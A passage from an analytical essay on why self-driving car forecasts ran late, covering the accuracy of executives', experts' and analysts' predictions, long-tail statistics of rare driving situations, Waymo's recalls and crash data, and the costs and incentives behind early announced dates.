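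He also got the order wrong. He expected taxis that used marked stops, like buses, to spread to 50 cities before any city had a service that went where the passenger wanted. Waymo instead offered the flexible service first, in a few cities.

Brooks's phrase "no earlier than" makes his record look better than single expected dates would, because an event counts against him if it comes early but not if it comes very late or never. Anyone could get a near-perfect record this way by choosing dates far enough in the future. Only one prediction in his table on cars also has a latest date. He predicted that between 2027 and 2031 some major city will close part of its area to parking and human drivers. He does, however, mark himself down for optimism when events are far behind his earliest date, as with electric cars, and he says he was a little too optimistic overall.

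How accurate Brooks's predictions look also depends on when they are scored. In January 2024, just after Cruise's cars had left the streets, the Los Angeles Times judged that his predictions had held up "very well". A year later, Brooks conceded that San Francisco seemed to have its driverless taxis.

### Late dates from inside the industry

Not everyone with something to sell gave early dates. Kalanick said in 2014 that he would see his drivers in 2035, a later date than Lyft's. He had just said that driverless cars would replace them, and Digital Trends suggested that he gave the date to calm them down. He had a reason to name a late year, as other executives had reasons to name early ones. He was also talking about the whole transition, which may well take until 2035 or longer, and gave no date for the first driverless taxi.

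Urmson is a better test, because he made two statements four years apart. In 2015, at Google, he said he was committed to making sure his son wouldn't need a driving test by 2019. By June 2019 he was running Aurora, which sells self-driving software, and he told Slate that he expected a few hundred or a few thousand vehicles within five years, a handful of cities in five to ten, and driverless cars everywhere in 30 to 50 (quoted in Slashdot's *How Close Are We to Self-Driving Cars, Really?*). Five years later Waymo was giving 50,000 rides a week, which would take roughly 400 cars if each gave as many rides as its cars did in 2026. Waymo was in five cities by the end of 2025. Urmson's 2019 forecast has been right so far, and he had a product to sell both times.

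Henrik Christensen, a robotics professor at the University of California San Diego, said in 2017 that driverless cars were 10 to 15 years away and that children born that year would never get to drive, according to Quartz. The first forecast was too pessimistic, since the first driverless taxis opened to the public three years later. The second was probably too optimistic, since most of those children will probably be able to get a licence when they are old enough, in about 2033.

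### Surveys

The best evidence on what engineers believed comes from a survey done before the excitement peaked. Underwood's *Automated, Connected, and Electric Vehicle Systems* (2014) asked 20 experts in robotics, cars and transport when various systems would reach the market. They answered three rounds of questions over a year and saw a summary of each other's answers between rounds. Their median forecast was 2025 for a car that could handle both motorways and ordinary streets, and stop safely if its driver didn't respond. For a car that needed no driver at all, such as a robotaxi, the median was 2030. The middle half of those answers ran from 2025 to 2035, but one panellist said 2019 and another said never.

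Most of the experts Underwood surveyed came from the car industry, yet their dates were four to twelve years later than those their industry's executives were soon giving in public. Underwood then put the same questions to about 560 attendees at a conference on automated vehicles. The 217 who replied also gave a median of 2030 for the robotaxi, but he had shown them the panel's answers first, so their agreement is weaker evidence than an independent survey's would have been.

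The median forecast of 2030 was too late for a driverless taxi limited to one area, which came to the Phoenix suburbs in 2020. Underwood described a car that could drive in cities and the countryside, on all kinds of road, without human help. Nobody has built one, and 2030 may well prove too early for it.

AI researchers were a little bolder. Machine-learning researchers surveyed for *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) gave 2027 as the date when AI would outperform humans at driving a truck. In 2027 it will be hard to say whether they were right. In a later survey from the same series, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the questions about truck drivers and other occupations were about whether machines could do the work better and more cheaply, regardless of whether anyone used them.

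The later survey also gives a reason to distrust any single date from such a poll, because the answers depended on how the question was worded. Grace and her colleagues asked some researchers how likely an event was by a fixed year, and others in which year it would reach a fixed probability. For machines that beat people at every task, the first group's median was 34 years away and the second group's was 17. The wording alone changed the median by a factor of two, about the same factor by which Baidu and GM were late.

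Laypeople were even bolder than specialists, at least about jobs in general. In *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017), non-experts thought an average of 36.5 occupations on a fixed list were at risk of automation, compared with 31.1 for AI experts.

### Bank analysts

Morgan Stanley's 2013–14 forecast is the one most often cited against analysts, but accounts of it conflict. Quartz reported that the bank expected the whole market to be driverless by 2026. According to Gardner Business Media's *Forecast*, the bank expected driverless cars to go on sale between 2018 and 2022 and to take roughly 20 more years to replace all other cars. HuffPost India gives 2026 as the start of the driverless "utopia", with every car included two decades later, and adds that drivers would have to stay attentive until then. Quartz seems to have mistaken the starting date for the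 finishing date, which makes the forecast look worse than it was. The forecast was still wrong, because nobody can yet buy a car that needs no driver.

The forecast wasn't independent of the carmakers either. It rested mainly on brainstorming sessions with car-industry executives, according to Gardner Business Media. Jonas disclosed on the first slide of *Energy Implications of Autonomous Vehicles* (2018) that the bank also seeks business from the companies it analyses. A columnist who saw the bank's chart in February 2014 had guessed that self-driving cars were "a decade or so" away and felt old-fashioned, according to Mother Jones' *Chart of the Day* (2014). Ten years later Waymo was carrying the public in Phoenix, so his guess was better than the bank's if taxis count.

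The bank's clients were bolder. Two thirds of respondents to its survey at a 2017 conference expected level 5 cars to cover most of the world's miles by 2035, according to Autocar Pro's *Morgan Stanley reveals 'Future of Transportation' survey results* (2017). More recent forecasts are cautious or hard to prove wrong. Morgan Stanley's *AI Is Coming to Your Steering Wheel* forecasts that vehicles with "partial to full automation" will rise from 8% in 2024 to 28% by 2030 in developed markets. Because partial automation counts, that could happen without any driverless cars. Goldman Sachs predicted in 2025 that America's robotaxis would increase from 1,500 that year to about 35,000 in 2030, according to Fortune (2026). If the 1,500 refers to the middle of 2025, that rate of growth gives about 3,600 by October 2026, when Waymo alone had about 4,000.

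### The error that is left

The four company promises with a measurable outcome had lateness ratios between 1.6 and 3.7, and many of the others never came true. The table below lists forecasts from forecasters with less to sell, plus Urmson's from 2019. Each is measured against today's self-driving taxis, which have remote helpers and operate in limited areas.

| Forecast | Event | Years allowed | Years taken | Lateness ratio |
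|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underwood's panel, 2014 | A driverless taxi | 16 | 6 | 0.4 |
| Christiano, 2016 | Ten cities | 7.25 | 9.9 to 10.3 | 1.4 |
| Brooks, 2018 | Ten cities | At least 7 | 8.1 | At most 1.2 |
| Brooks, 2018 | Free choice of stops in a major city | At least 14 | At most 7 | At most 0.5 |
| Urmson, 2019 | A handful of cities | 5 to 10 | About 6 | 0.6 to 1.2 |
| Christiano, 2023 | Ten of the 50 largest cities | 2.5 | 2.7 to 3.0 | 1.1 to 1.2 |

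Forecasters with nothing to sell still made large errors, but their forecasts, unlike those of people with something to sell, were not almost all too early. The worst of the late results is 1.4, and two of the forecasts were too pessimistic by half or more. Under a stricter definition of the taxi, the events in those two forecasts would not have happened yet, so those errors would disappear, but Christiano's error would be much worse.

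Six forecasts by four sources are a small sample, and a biased one, because people who publish a date and return to check it are probably more careful than most. But the forecasts suggest that someone who expected an event in seven years should have been ready for it to take anything from about three to ten. Someone who trusted Underwood's engineers over the companies in 2016 would have been surprised by how soon driverless taxis came to Phoenix.

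## Rare situations and the reliability that driving demands

From 2009 to 2015, Google's test cars drove about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode, with trained staff ready to take over. They had 11 crashes, none fatal, according to *Driving to Safety* (2016) by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND. Anyone who saw that record, or rode in one of the cars, could easily have thought the work was almost finished.

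The usual explanation for the delay is the long tail, the many kinds of situation that are each rare but together common enough to determine whether a car is safe. A demonstration covers too few miles to reveal them. The time needed to find and fix them is less certain, because it depends on how rare they are and on whether the fixes work.

### What a faultless drive shows

Suppose a car has the same small chance p of failing on every mile. Its chance of driving n miles without a failure is (1 − p)^n, which is very close to e^(−pn). By convention, statisticians rule out, with 95% confidence, any value of p that would give such a run a chance of less than 5%. The chance is exactly 5% when pn equals the natural logarithm of 20, which is about 3, so

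highest plausible failure rate ≈ 3/n

A faultless 30-mile demonstration is therefore consistent with a car that fails every ten miles on average. The drive from New York to Los Angeles that Musk promised for 2017 is about 2,800 miles. If Tesla had completed it, that would have been consistent with a failure about every 930 miles. Even that figure is generous, because the formula assumes that the miles are typical of those the car will drive later and that the company counts every attempt. Musk's promise required neither.

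Kalra and Paddock applied the same reasoning to deaths. Crashes killed 32,719 people in the United States in 2013, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles, the distance a fleet would have to drive without killing anyone to show, with 95% confidence, that it was no deadlier than human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to drive that far.

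Real cars do fail, and showing that they are safer than people takes far longer.

| What the company wants to show | Miles needed, judging by deaths | Miles needed, judging by reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| The car is no worse than people, given no failures at all | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| The car's failure rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| The car is 20% safer than people | 11 billion | 161 million |

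The 8.8 billion miles is the distance over which 96 deaths would occur at the human rate. A 20% margin of error requires 96 deaths because the relative margin of error on a count of x events is about 1.96/√x. The last row assumes that the company wants an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. If the car were only 5% safer than people, the company would have to drive 215 billion miles.

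*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that RAND's model and two similar ones rely on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. Kalra and Paddock calculated the 275 million miles without the normal distribution, so the objection does not affect that figure. It also matters little at 11 billion miles, where they would expect about 99 deaths, but it does matter for a car that is much safer than people. A fleet ten times safer would have roughly a three in four chance of driving 275 million miles without a death, and so of passing that test in a fortieth of the 11 billion miles. The very large figures are for a car only slightly better than a person. Still, at Google's pace up to 2015, even 275 million miles would have taken more than a thousand years.

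### Why testing finds so little

A company could in theory build a safe car long before it could prove that the car was safe. But the long tail of rare situations is a reason to think that building one is slow too.

Philip Koopman, who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, gave an example in slides for a NASA workshop (Koopman, 2018). Two cars each meet a dangerous surprise once in a million miles, and each company tests its car for a billion miles and fixes whatever it finds. The first car has 100 possible surprises, each occurring once in 100 million miles. Testing reveals each about ten times, and with luck the engineers fix them all. The second car has 100,000 possible surprises, each occurring once in 100 billion miles. Testing reveals about 1% of them, so after the fixes the car still meets a surprise every 1.01 million miles.

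Both cars fail equally often at the start of testing, so nobody could tell them apart. A forecaster who assumed the first kind of tail would expect a safe car soon, while one who assumed the second would expect almost no progress. In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), Koopman called this a ceiling on the method of driving until the car fails and then fixing the failure.

There are so many kinds of situation partly because ordinary things combine. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman compares two scenes that each contain a stop sign, a pole and a person with a hand on the pole. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the car should stop, let the person cross if they want to, and drive on. If the person is a construction worker holding the pole, the car should wait until the worker turns the sign round. A company's training data could contain thousands of poles,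 people and stop signs without containing that difference. (Some situations are strange in themselves. Koopman has seen stop signs at naval air stations that tell drivers to give way to fighter jets.)

Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of Rarity" for Autonomous Vehicles*, instead trace the long tail to the rarity of dangerous events combined with the "high dimensionality" of driving, meaning that it takes a great many variables to fully describe a traffic scene. American drivers have a reported injury about once every 1.3 million miles, so most logs of a million miles contain at most one or two, and the rest of the data is of little use for learning how such crashes happen. They say the same problem affects other systems where failures are rare and serious, such as medical diagnosis and aircraft.

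The two accounts suggest different remedies. If the problem is that known dangers seldom occur, engineers can stage them on a test track or in a simulator, but they can't do this if nobody has thought of most of the dangers.

### The price of each nine

Engineers count reliability in nines. Each additional nine cuts the failure rate tenfold, as when a system goes from working 99% of the time to 99.9%. A self-driving car company needs to drive more miles to reach each one.

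The answer depends on how much of driving is made up of rare situations. The calculation below is an illustration, because nobody has counted the kinds of driving situation. It assumes that their frequencies follow a power law, so that the kth most common kind occurs on a fraction c/k^s of miles, where c is a constant and s is greater than 1. A smaller s means a heavier tail, with rare kinds making up more of the driving.

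After n miles, the car has probably met every kind that turns up more often than once in n miles. Those are the kinds up to number K, where c/K^s = 1/n, so K = (cn)^(1/s). The kinds beyond K together make up a share of driving roughly proportional to K^(1−s). Putting in the value of K gives

share of driving made up of kinds not yet met ∝ n^−(1−1/s)

If s is 2, the unmet share is inversely proportional to the square root of the distance. Suppose every mile brings one situation. After 10,000 miles, about 0.7% of miles would bring a new one, after a million miles about 0.07%, and after 100 million miles about 0.007%. Each additional nine takes 100 times the total distance. With heavier tails, the required distance rises even faster.

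| s | Miles needed for a tenfold cut | Kinds of situation met by then |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 32 times as many | 3 times as many |
| 2 | 100 times | 10 times |
| 1.5 | 1,000 times | 100 times |
| 1.2 | 1,000,000 times | 100,000 times |

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's work on self-driving AI until 2022, has a more encouraging rule. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he attributed the slow progress of self-driving to a "march of nines", in which each additional nine of reliability takes the same amount of work. He thought Tesla had got through two or three nines in his five years there.

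Under the power law, that can be true only if both the distance driven and the breadth of each fix grow. When s is 2, the distance has to multiply by 100 for every nine, which an exponentially growing fleet can do in a constant amount of time. Waymo's paid rides grew tenfold in under two years. If its miles kept growing at that rate, it would gain a nine about every four years when s is 2 and every six when s is 1.5. The company also meets ten times as many kinds of situation for each nine when s is 2, so engineers who fix them one by one have ten times as much to do. Their work stays constant only if each fix covers ten times as many kinds as fixes did for the previous nine.

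The same arithmetic suggests why a sensible person could have been too optimistic. Suppose a company's miles grow exponentially and a forecaster assumes that failures will fall in proportion, so that ten times the miles brings a tenth of the failures. Under the power law, the safe car then takes s/(s−1) times as long as the forecaster expects, which is twice as long if s is 2 and three times as long if s is 1.5. Any s between about 1.4 and 2.7 would produce the companies' lateness ratios of 1.6 to 3.7. However, ordinary salesmanship could also explain those ratios, and no executive is known to have made the forecaster's assumption.

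There is some evidence for power laws on the road. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior*, found that one formula of this type describes the random variation in how both people and automated cars drive, especially at the rare extremes. But the illustration depends on how often each kind of situation comes up, which might not follow a power law even if driving behaviour does.

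The illustration is also too harsh in counting every new kind of situation as a failure, since software often handles situations it has never encountered. And it assumes that a company needs to encounter a situation only once to learn to handle it. Waymo's recent troubles are a good test of that assumption.

### Floods, school buses and closed lanes

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo taxi in San Antonio came to a flooded road with a 40-mile-an-hour limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a filing with the federal road-safety regulator, the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove into it. The Next Web (2026) reported that no one was hurt.

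Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles, but none had to go to a garage because the first remedy was a change to where and when they could drive. On the day of the incident, Waymo used weather rules and new maps to keep its cars away from fast roads that were likely to flood, and it began work on a permanent fix. These restrictions did not teach the cars to handle flooded roads.

Limiting where and when a car drives is the easiest way to reduce the number of rare situations it must handle, and it explains much of what arrived and when. A taxi that stays in Chandler and doesn't go out in the rain meets far fewer kinds of situation than a car that can go anywhere. Such taxis carried passengers without a driver in 2019, but nobody has yet built a car that can drive itself anywhere.

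School buses are common, so they fit the long-tail account less well. In most of America, drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In the autumn of 2025, the regulator began investigating Waymo after one of its cars in Georgia failed to do so properly. Waymo found a software fault that let cars slow or stop for a bus and then drive on. It updated the software on 17 November and said it believed its cars now did better than human drivers, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles in December, and it ran tests with the Austin school district's buses.

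*Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026) reports that the district had confirmed 24 violations by 20 January 2026, some of them after both the update and the recall. The National Transportation Safety Board described one of them in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January an empty Waymo car stopped for a bus in Austin and sent its remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An assistant in Michigan answered no, and the car drove past the bus while children were boarding.

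So the software acted correctly and a person made the mistake. Five human drivers also passed the same bus, four of them before the Waymo car moved. Waymo may have been right that its cars did better than people, but nobody has published how often Austin's drivers pass stopped school buses. A school district will also reasonably want Waymo's cars to do so less often than people do.

Closed lanes are also common, but no two sets of roadworks look alike. Waymo began taking passengers on California's freeways in November 2025. It stopped freeway rides nationwide in May 2026 after cars drove into construction zones, and brought them back gradually from late July. On 5 November, three of its cars entered a closed section of Route 101 near Burlingame. In a separate incident, a Waymo car tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. California called the freeway service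 an "imminent hazard" and barred it on 11 November, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026). Waymo again stopped driverless freeway rides everywhere.

Waymo then filed two recalls on one day, one for the closed lanes and one for police hand signals. Each covered all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, as Rivers (2026) reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. In May, a car had stopped at an officer's signal, but it rolled forward and hit another vehicle after passing traffic hid the officer, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*. Waymo has updated the software for hand signals, but its remedy for closed lanes, as for floods, is to keep its cars away from them.

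Koopman would still call all of these edge cases, because for him an edge case is anything with too few examples in the training data, however common it is on the road. That definition lets the theory explain the school bus failures. But if any mistake is by definition an edge case, as he argues, then no mistake could count against the theory. The stricter version, in which cars fail because the situations are rare, explains the failure in the flood better than the failures with school buses.

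If engineers have to see each kind of situation ten times before they get the fix right, every distance in the power-law illustration becomes ten times longer, but each further nine of reliability still requires multiplying the miles by the same factor. Situations that engineers can never fix would be a much bigger problem.

### When the whole fleet meets the same situation

The power law treats each mile as independent, but some rare situations affect every car in a city at once. In December 2025, for example, a power cut in San Francisco left Waymo's taxis blocking junctions, even though engineers had foreseen dark traffic signals and given the software a rule for them.

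Waymo designed its cars' system for requesting confirmation when it had few cars, and the system had worked in smaller outages, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). This time too many cars sent requests at once. Waymo paused the service, had the cars pull over, and brought them back to their depots in waves. It then began giving its cars information about regional outages so that they could more decisively cross junctions where the traffic lights were out.

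Koopman points out in Yoshida's *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?* that if a fleet of 1,000 cars meets dark traffic signals and 98% of the cars handle them correctly, 20 cars are in trouble at once. Human drivers make different mistakes at different moments, but cars running the same software can all make the same mistake. A company that tests cars one at a time won't find this problem, however many miles they drive.

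The outage and the Austin bus incident also show how much these taxis depend on remote staff. Remote assistance lets a company run taxis before the software can handle everything, because the car only has to recognise that it needs help. Koopman notes that this works only if the car asks for help and the assistant understands the scene, has the time and controls to act, and doesn't make a mistake. Getting the car to ask is hard because machine-learning systems tend to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations. In San Francisco the assistants ran out of time, and in Austin one made a mistake.

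### Simulation, sensors and learned driving

Kalra and Paddock concluded in 2016 that developers could not "drive their way to safety" and would need other methods, including simulation. One such method, rare-event simulation, produces dangerous conditions far more often than they occur on the road, then adjusts the statistics to account for this. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) starts from the difficulty of defining correct driving, such as whether it is correct for a car to run a red light to escape an out-of-control truck. The method avoids this difficulty by measuring how close the simulated car comes to a collision, usually as the number of seconds left before impact, and estimating how often that measure falls below a safe limit.

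Simulation is a good answer to Liu and Feng's problem, since a company can run a known danger thousands of times overnight. It helps less with Koopman's, because its estimates are only as good as its model of traffic, and a situation that nobody put into the model can't turn up in the results. An engineer could easily have simulated an officer disappearing behind passing traffic, but would have had to imagine it first.

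Better sensors would not have prevented most of these failures. The car in San Antonio detected the water, the car in Austin stopped for the bus, and the car at the police junction obeyed the officer until it lost sight of him. In each case, the car made its mistake after detection. Sensors probably matter much more for ordinary driving tasks, such as seeing a pedestrian at night.

Learned driving models have changed more, though not only for the better. In an end-to-end system, engineers train one network to go from sensor data to driving decisions, instead of writing separate rules for each step. What the network learns in one situation can carry over to others, which is the growing breadth that Karpathy's rule requires. Waymo's recent expansion is the best sign that something like this is happening. If every city had an entirely new set of rare situations, the company probably could not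 have opened in ten of them in ten months. But Waymo chose the cities, and few of them get much snow.

The drawback is that when a network has learned something bad, engineers have to find training data that changes the behaviour, because they can't simply rewrite a rule. Koopman suspects this is why the school-bus fix failed, although he calls it speculation. He thinks it will take at least a decade to catch enough rare situations for the remaining risk to be acceptable, "if it can be done at all".

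### Waymo's crash record

The crash figures are much better than that pessimism suggests. Waymo compares its cars with average human drivers covering the same distance in the same parts of the same cities. The counts below are calculated from its percentages and cover the 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026.

| Crashes, whoever was at fault | Waymo | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Someone seriously injured or killed | 3 | 58 |
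| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 |
| An airbag went off in any vehicle | 80 | 437 |

Waymo has an interest in these numbers, but it counts crashes from reports it must file by law, and it publishes the list so that others can check it. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an independent group, studied about 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 and found that Waymo had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). Waymo did worse than human drivers in one of the four cities studied, Austin.

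Chance can't plausibly explain the gap in serious crashes between Waymo's cars and human drivers. Waymo's fleet has had three, which raises the 3/n bound to about 7.8/n, so its highest plausible rate is one serious crash in 35 million miles. Human drivers on the same streets have one in about 4.7 million miles, a rate about seven times higher.

Waymo has not driven enough miles to show a reduction in deaths unless the reduction is very large. Its total is almost exactly the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated, but at the national rate they used, human drivers would have caused only about three deaths over that distance. Waymo has also changed its software many times. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Fortune that this makes it hard to draw firm conclusions about the present system from miles that older versions drove.

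A car can also have a good crash record without handling rare situations well. A large share of human crashes come from ordinary lapses that software avoids, such as drinking or looking at a phone. Kalra and Paddock report that alcohol was involved in 41% of fatal crashes and distraction in 10%. A car that drove attentively and stopped whenever it met something it couldn't interpret could have far fewer crashes than the average person and still block junctions in a power cut. Crash figures leave out blocked junctions, and they leave out cases where a car passes a school bus without hitting a child. In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman treats a lower average rate of harm as only the starting point for deciding whether cars are safe enough.

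Still, Waymo's cars have met many strange situations in 271 million miles, and they have been in only three crashes in which someone was seriously injured or killed. If untested situations were as dangerous as the most pessimistic view implies, there should have been many more such crashes. Within the areas where Waymo operates, with remote staff to help and cars allowed to avoid floods, rare situations have been manageable as far as serious injuries are concerned.

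It is less clear how far that result extends. Analysts quoted by Quartz (2026) point out that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped, and Waymo's comparison with human drivers covers only surface streets. It excludes freeways, where Waymo tested for years before carrying its first passengers in California, and where the state intervened twice within the following twelve months.

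## Cost, regulation and the incentive to announce early dates

A forecast can miss because the event was delayed or because the date was too early from the start. Rare situations on the road delayed self-driving cars, and a lack of money or permits could have done so too. Commercial incentives, however, can change the date a company announces without affecting the engineering.

### Why Ford and GM gave up

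In October 2022 Ford told investors that it was closing Argo AI, the self-driving company it controlled jointly with Volkswagen, and writing down its investment by $2.7 billion (Ford, 2022). Jim Farley, the chief executive, cited an estimate that the industry had put more than $100 billion into level 4 without anyone finding a business model that was profitable at scale. John Lawler, the finance chief, expected finding one to take at least five more years. Ford preferred to spend on driver assistance, which it could sell to many more customers much sooner, and planned to move several hundred Argo staff to that work.

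Ford wasn't short of cash. Lawler said it had $32 billion, and Doug Field, who ran its advanced technology, said good engineers were scarcer than capital. Farley also listed what level 4 still lacked, including cheap, reliable sensors, software that could run on a car's limited computing power, and neural networks that could drive more safely than people in complicated cities. So Ford's decision was largely a financial response to a technical delay. In 2017, Ford had expected to bring level 4 broadly to market by 2021, according to Just Auto's *Argo AI wind down costs Ford in Q3*. It closed Argo ten months after that deadline passed.

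Lawler's estimate has held up so far. His five years run to October 2027, and Waymo still doesn't make a profit, according to Banyan Hill's investment newsletter *The Robotaxi Race Just Got Serious*. Waymo's parent, Alphabet, doesn't publish Waymo's results separately, however. Lawler's estimate may also be biased, since a company leaving a business has as much incentive to give a distant date as a new entrant has to give an early one.

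GM stopped paying for Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024, citing growing competition and the time and resources needed to expand (GM, 2024). Cruise had adjusted operating losses of $2.7 billion in 2023 and $1.7 billion in 2024, according to Quartz's *General Motors Company (GM) reports earnings*. GM's finance chief, Paul Jacobson, said the company had already invested $10 billion and had talked to potential outside investors but found no acceptable deal, according to S&P Global's *General Motors plans to no longer fund Cruise’s robo-taxi development*. He expected to cut annual spending of about $2 billion by more than half. In 2023 Mary Barra, the chief executive, had said Cruise could bring in $50 billion a year by 2030. When she closed the service, she called running a robotaxi fleet "not our core business", according to CarSifu's *GM to exit loss-making Cruise robotaxi business*.

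Money explains why Ford never launched and why Cruise's taxis disappeared. It doesn't explain why either company was late, since GM postponed Cruise's 2019 launch to do more testing while it was still spending freely. Money explains Google's delay even less well, because its parent company, Alphabet, kept funding the work throughout. The Alphabet division that includes Waymo was still losing billions of dollars in 2026.

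### What a taxi without a driver costs

A driver can account for more than half the cost of a conventional taxi (Salvador, 2026, *Driverless taxis still need workers, and that may shape robotaxi economics*). Removing the driver should make rides much cheaper, but robotaxis still cost passengers more than ride-hailing in the United States and China (International Energy Agency, *Autonomous vehicles*). In late 2025 the average Waymo ride cost $19.69, compared with $17.47 for Uber and $15.47 for Lyft (This Life Mag, 2026, *Waymo Closes in on Uber and Lyft Prices*). Tesla charged $8.17, but it was probably undercutting its rivals to win customers, so that fare is a poor guide to its costs.

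According to Banyan Hill, analysts estimate that some of Waymo's older Jaguars, which have 29 cameras, five lidars (laser sensors) and six radars, cost well over $100,000 each. Waymo's newer system has 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars. Outside estimates of its price, which Waymo hasn't confirmed, are below $20,000, not counting the vehicle.

Whether $100,000 is too much depends on how often the car carries someone. In February 2026 Waymo's cars averaged about 19 rides a day. A $100,000 car that kept this up for five years would cost about $3 a ride, compared with about $27 at two rides a day. *Modeling the operational and labor costs of autonomous robotaxi services* (Kaplan, Nurullaeva and Helveston, 2024) uses a much fuller model and similarly finds that a robotaxi's competitiveness depends mostly on how busy it is and how far it drives in a year.

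Empty driving is a serious cost for Waymo. In the third quarter of 2026, 47.9% of its miles in California had no passenger, up from 41.1% in the second, so the fare for each passenger mile had to cover about 1.9 miles of driving. Rides fell 3% while total miles rose 18%. Hubbard suggests that Waymo may have added cars faster than customers, sent cars to prepare new areas, or spread its cars inefficiently while freeway service was returning. The first two would be temporary costs of growth, so if they are the main causes, the empty share should fall again.

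Each new city also brings set-up costs. On Ford's 2022 call, Farley said that mapping, the fleet and limits such as weather required investment beyond the technology, and that this was a big factor in the company's thinking. BCG's *Here at last the evolution of the robotaxi* (2026) describes a clear path to 80 cents per kilometre in the United States, which would make robotaxis cheaper than taxis and ride-hailing in many regions. It still forecasts a gradual spread, because of practical conditions rather than any lack of potential in the technology.

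Support staff cost less than they first appear to. In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 remote assistance staff on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). At 400,000 rides a week, that is less than two minutes of their time per ride. Waymo also needs cleaners, mechanics and people to plug the cars in. Brooks describes an app, Honk, through which Waymo pays people around $20 for small jobs such as closing a door a passenger left open. Kaplan and her colleagues estimated that replacing ordinary taxis with robotaxis would remove 57% to 76% of frontline jobs, which still leaves a substantial wage bill.

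These costs help explain why robotaxis have spread slowly and why their rides aren't cheap. They don't explain why no company in 2018 was offering the public rides with nobody at the wheel at any price. Some of the costs also come from weak software, since better software would have let the cars run with fewer sensors, remote staff and rescues.

### Permits, the pandemic and public trust

Permits did delay some services. California's regulator approved Waymo's expansion into San Diego in mid-August 2026, and Waymo opened there on 1 September, so it was probably ready before it had permission. In July 2026 Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, got a two-year federal exemption to deploy up to 2,500 taxis a year without steering wheels or pedals. The car Ford promised for 2021 might have needed a similar exemption. In China, regulators long required about one remote operator for every three cars,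 though they have since loosened the rule, according to Human Progress' *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents* (2026). At that ratio Waymo would have needed 1,000 people on duty instead of 70.

But regulation is a poor explanation for delays where there was little of it. Texas imposed few requirements on Tesla, which still had only 59 robotaxis there in June 2026. Arizona had invited companies to test self-driving cars, yet Waymo didn't open a driverless service to the public there until October 2020. The pandemic began too late to explain missed dates before 2020, and it didn't stop Waymo's launch. Loss of trust after crashes helped end two programmes. Uber sold its self-driving business two years after one of its test cars killed a woman in Arizona in 2018, and Cruise never resumed driverless rides after its 2023 crash (Mathews, 2024, *With General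 Motors pulling the plug on Cruise*).

### What an early date was worth

Announcing an early date could help a company raise its share price, recruit staff, attract outside investment and collect money from customers. Tesla is the clearest example of the effect on share price. Its car business had been declining for years, yet its market value reached new highs, which the Los Angeles Times attributes almost entirely to Musk's promises about self-driving cars and robots. Tesla had also taken advance payments from buyers for self-driving software.

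The evidence on recruits and investment is more indirect. In 2016 GM paid $1 billion for Cruise, which had fewer than 50 people, or more than $20 million per person. With engineers that scarce, a company that said it was ten years from a product would have found it harder to attract them than one that said three. On investment, Farley told analysts in 2022 that raising money for level 4 on the public markets had become much harder, and that this had influenced Ford's decision.

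None of this shows that an executive announced a date he didn't believe. One way to test whether incentives led to early dates is to look at companies that had similar incentives but were cautious. Toyota's Gill Pratt was publicly cautious in 2017, so the incentive didn't make everyone optimistic, but Toyota made its money from ordinary cars and didn't need investors to believe in driverless ones. Chris Urmson had more to gain from optimism at Aurora in 2019, and he said driverless cars would take 30 to 50 years to be everywhere. But by then GM and Ford were retreating from their own dates, and a cautious forecast may have made a young company sound more credible.

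Promises that companies repeat after missing them are better evidence of this incentive. Someone who has made an honest mistake should allow more time next time, as Lyft did when it replaced Zimmer's five years with ten. But Musk allowed three years in 2015, less than two in both 2016 and 2019, and about a year and a half in 2025. In December 2026 he gave a date in the following year. He may sincerely believe each date, but investors didn't punish Tesla for the earlier misses, so he had little reason to change.

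Tesla has been more cautious in practice than Musk has been in his forecasts. It kept human monitors in its cars and ran a tiny fleet where the law would have allowed a bigger one. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, told the Los Angeles Times that Tesla was "clearly not confident in the reliability of their technologies". If he is right, the number of cars a company runs without a monitor inside is a better guide to its confidence in the technology than its chief executive's public statements.

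Incentives are most useful for explaining why executives promised driverless cars by 2021 when the median forecast from Underwood's panel was 2030. They can't account for every early date, because Christiano had nothing to sell and his bets on ten cities were still too early. They also can't explain why the cars took as long as they did.

### From a car you own to a taxi in a mapped area

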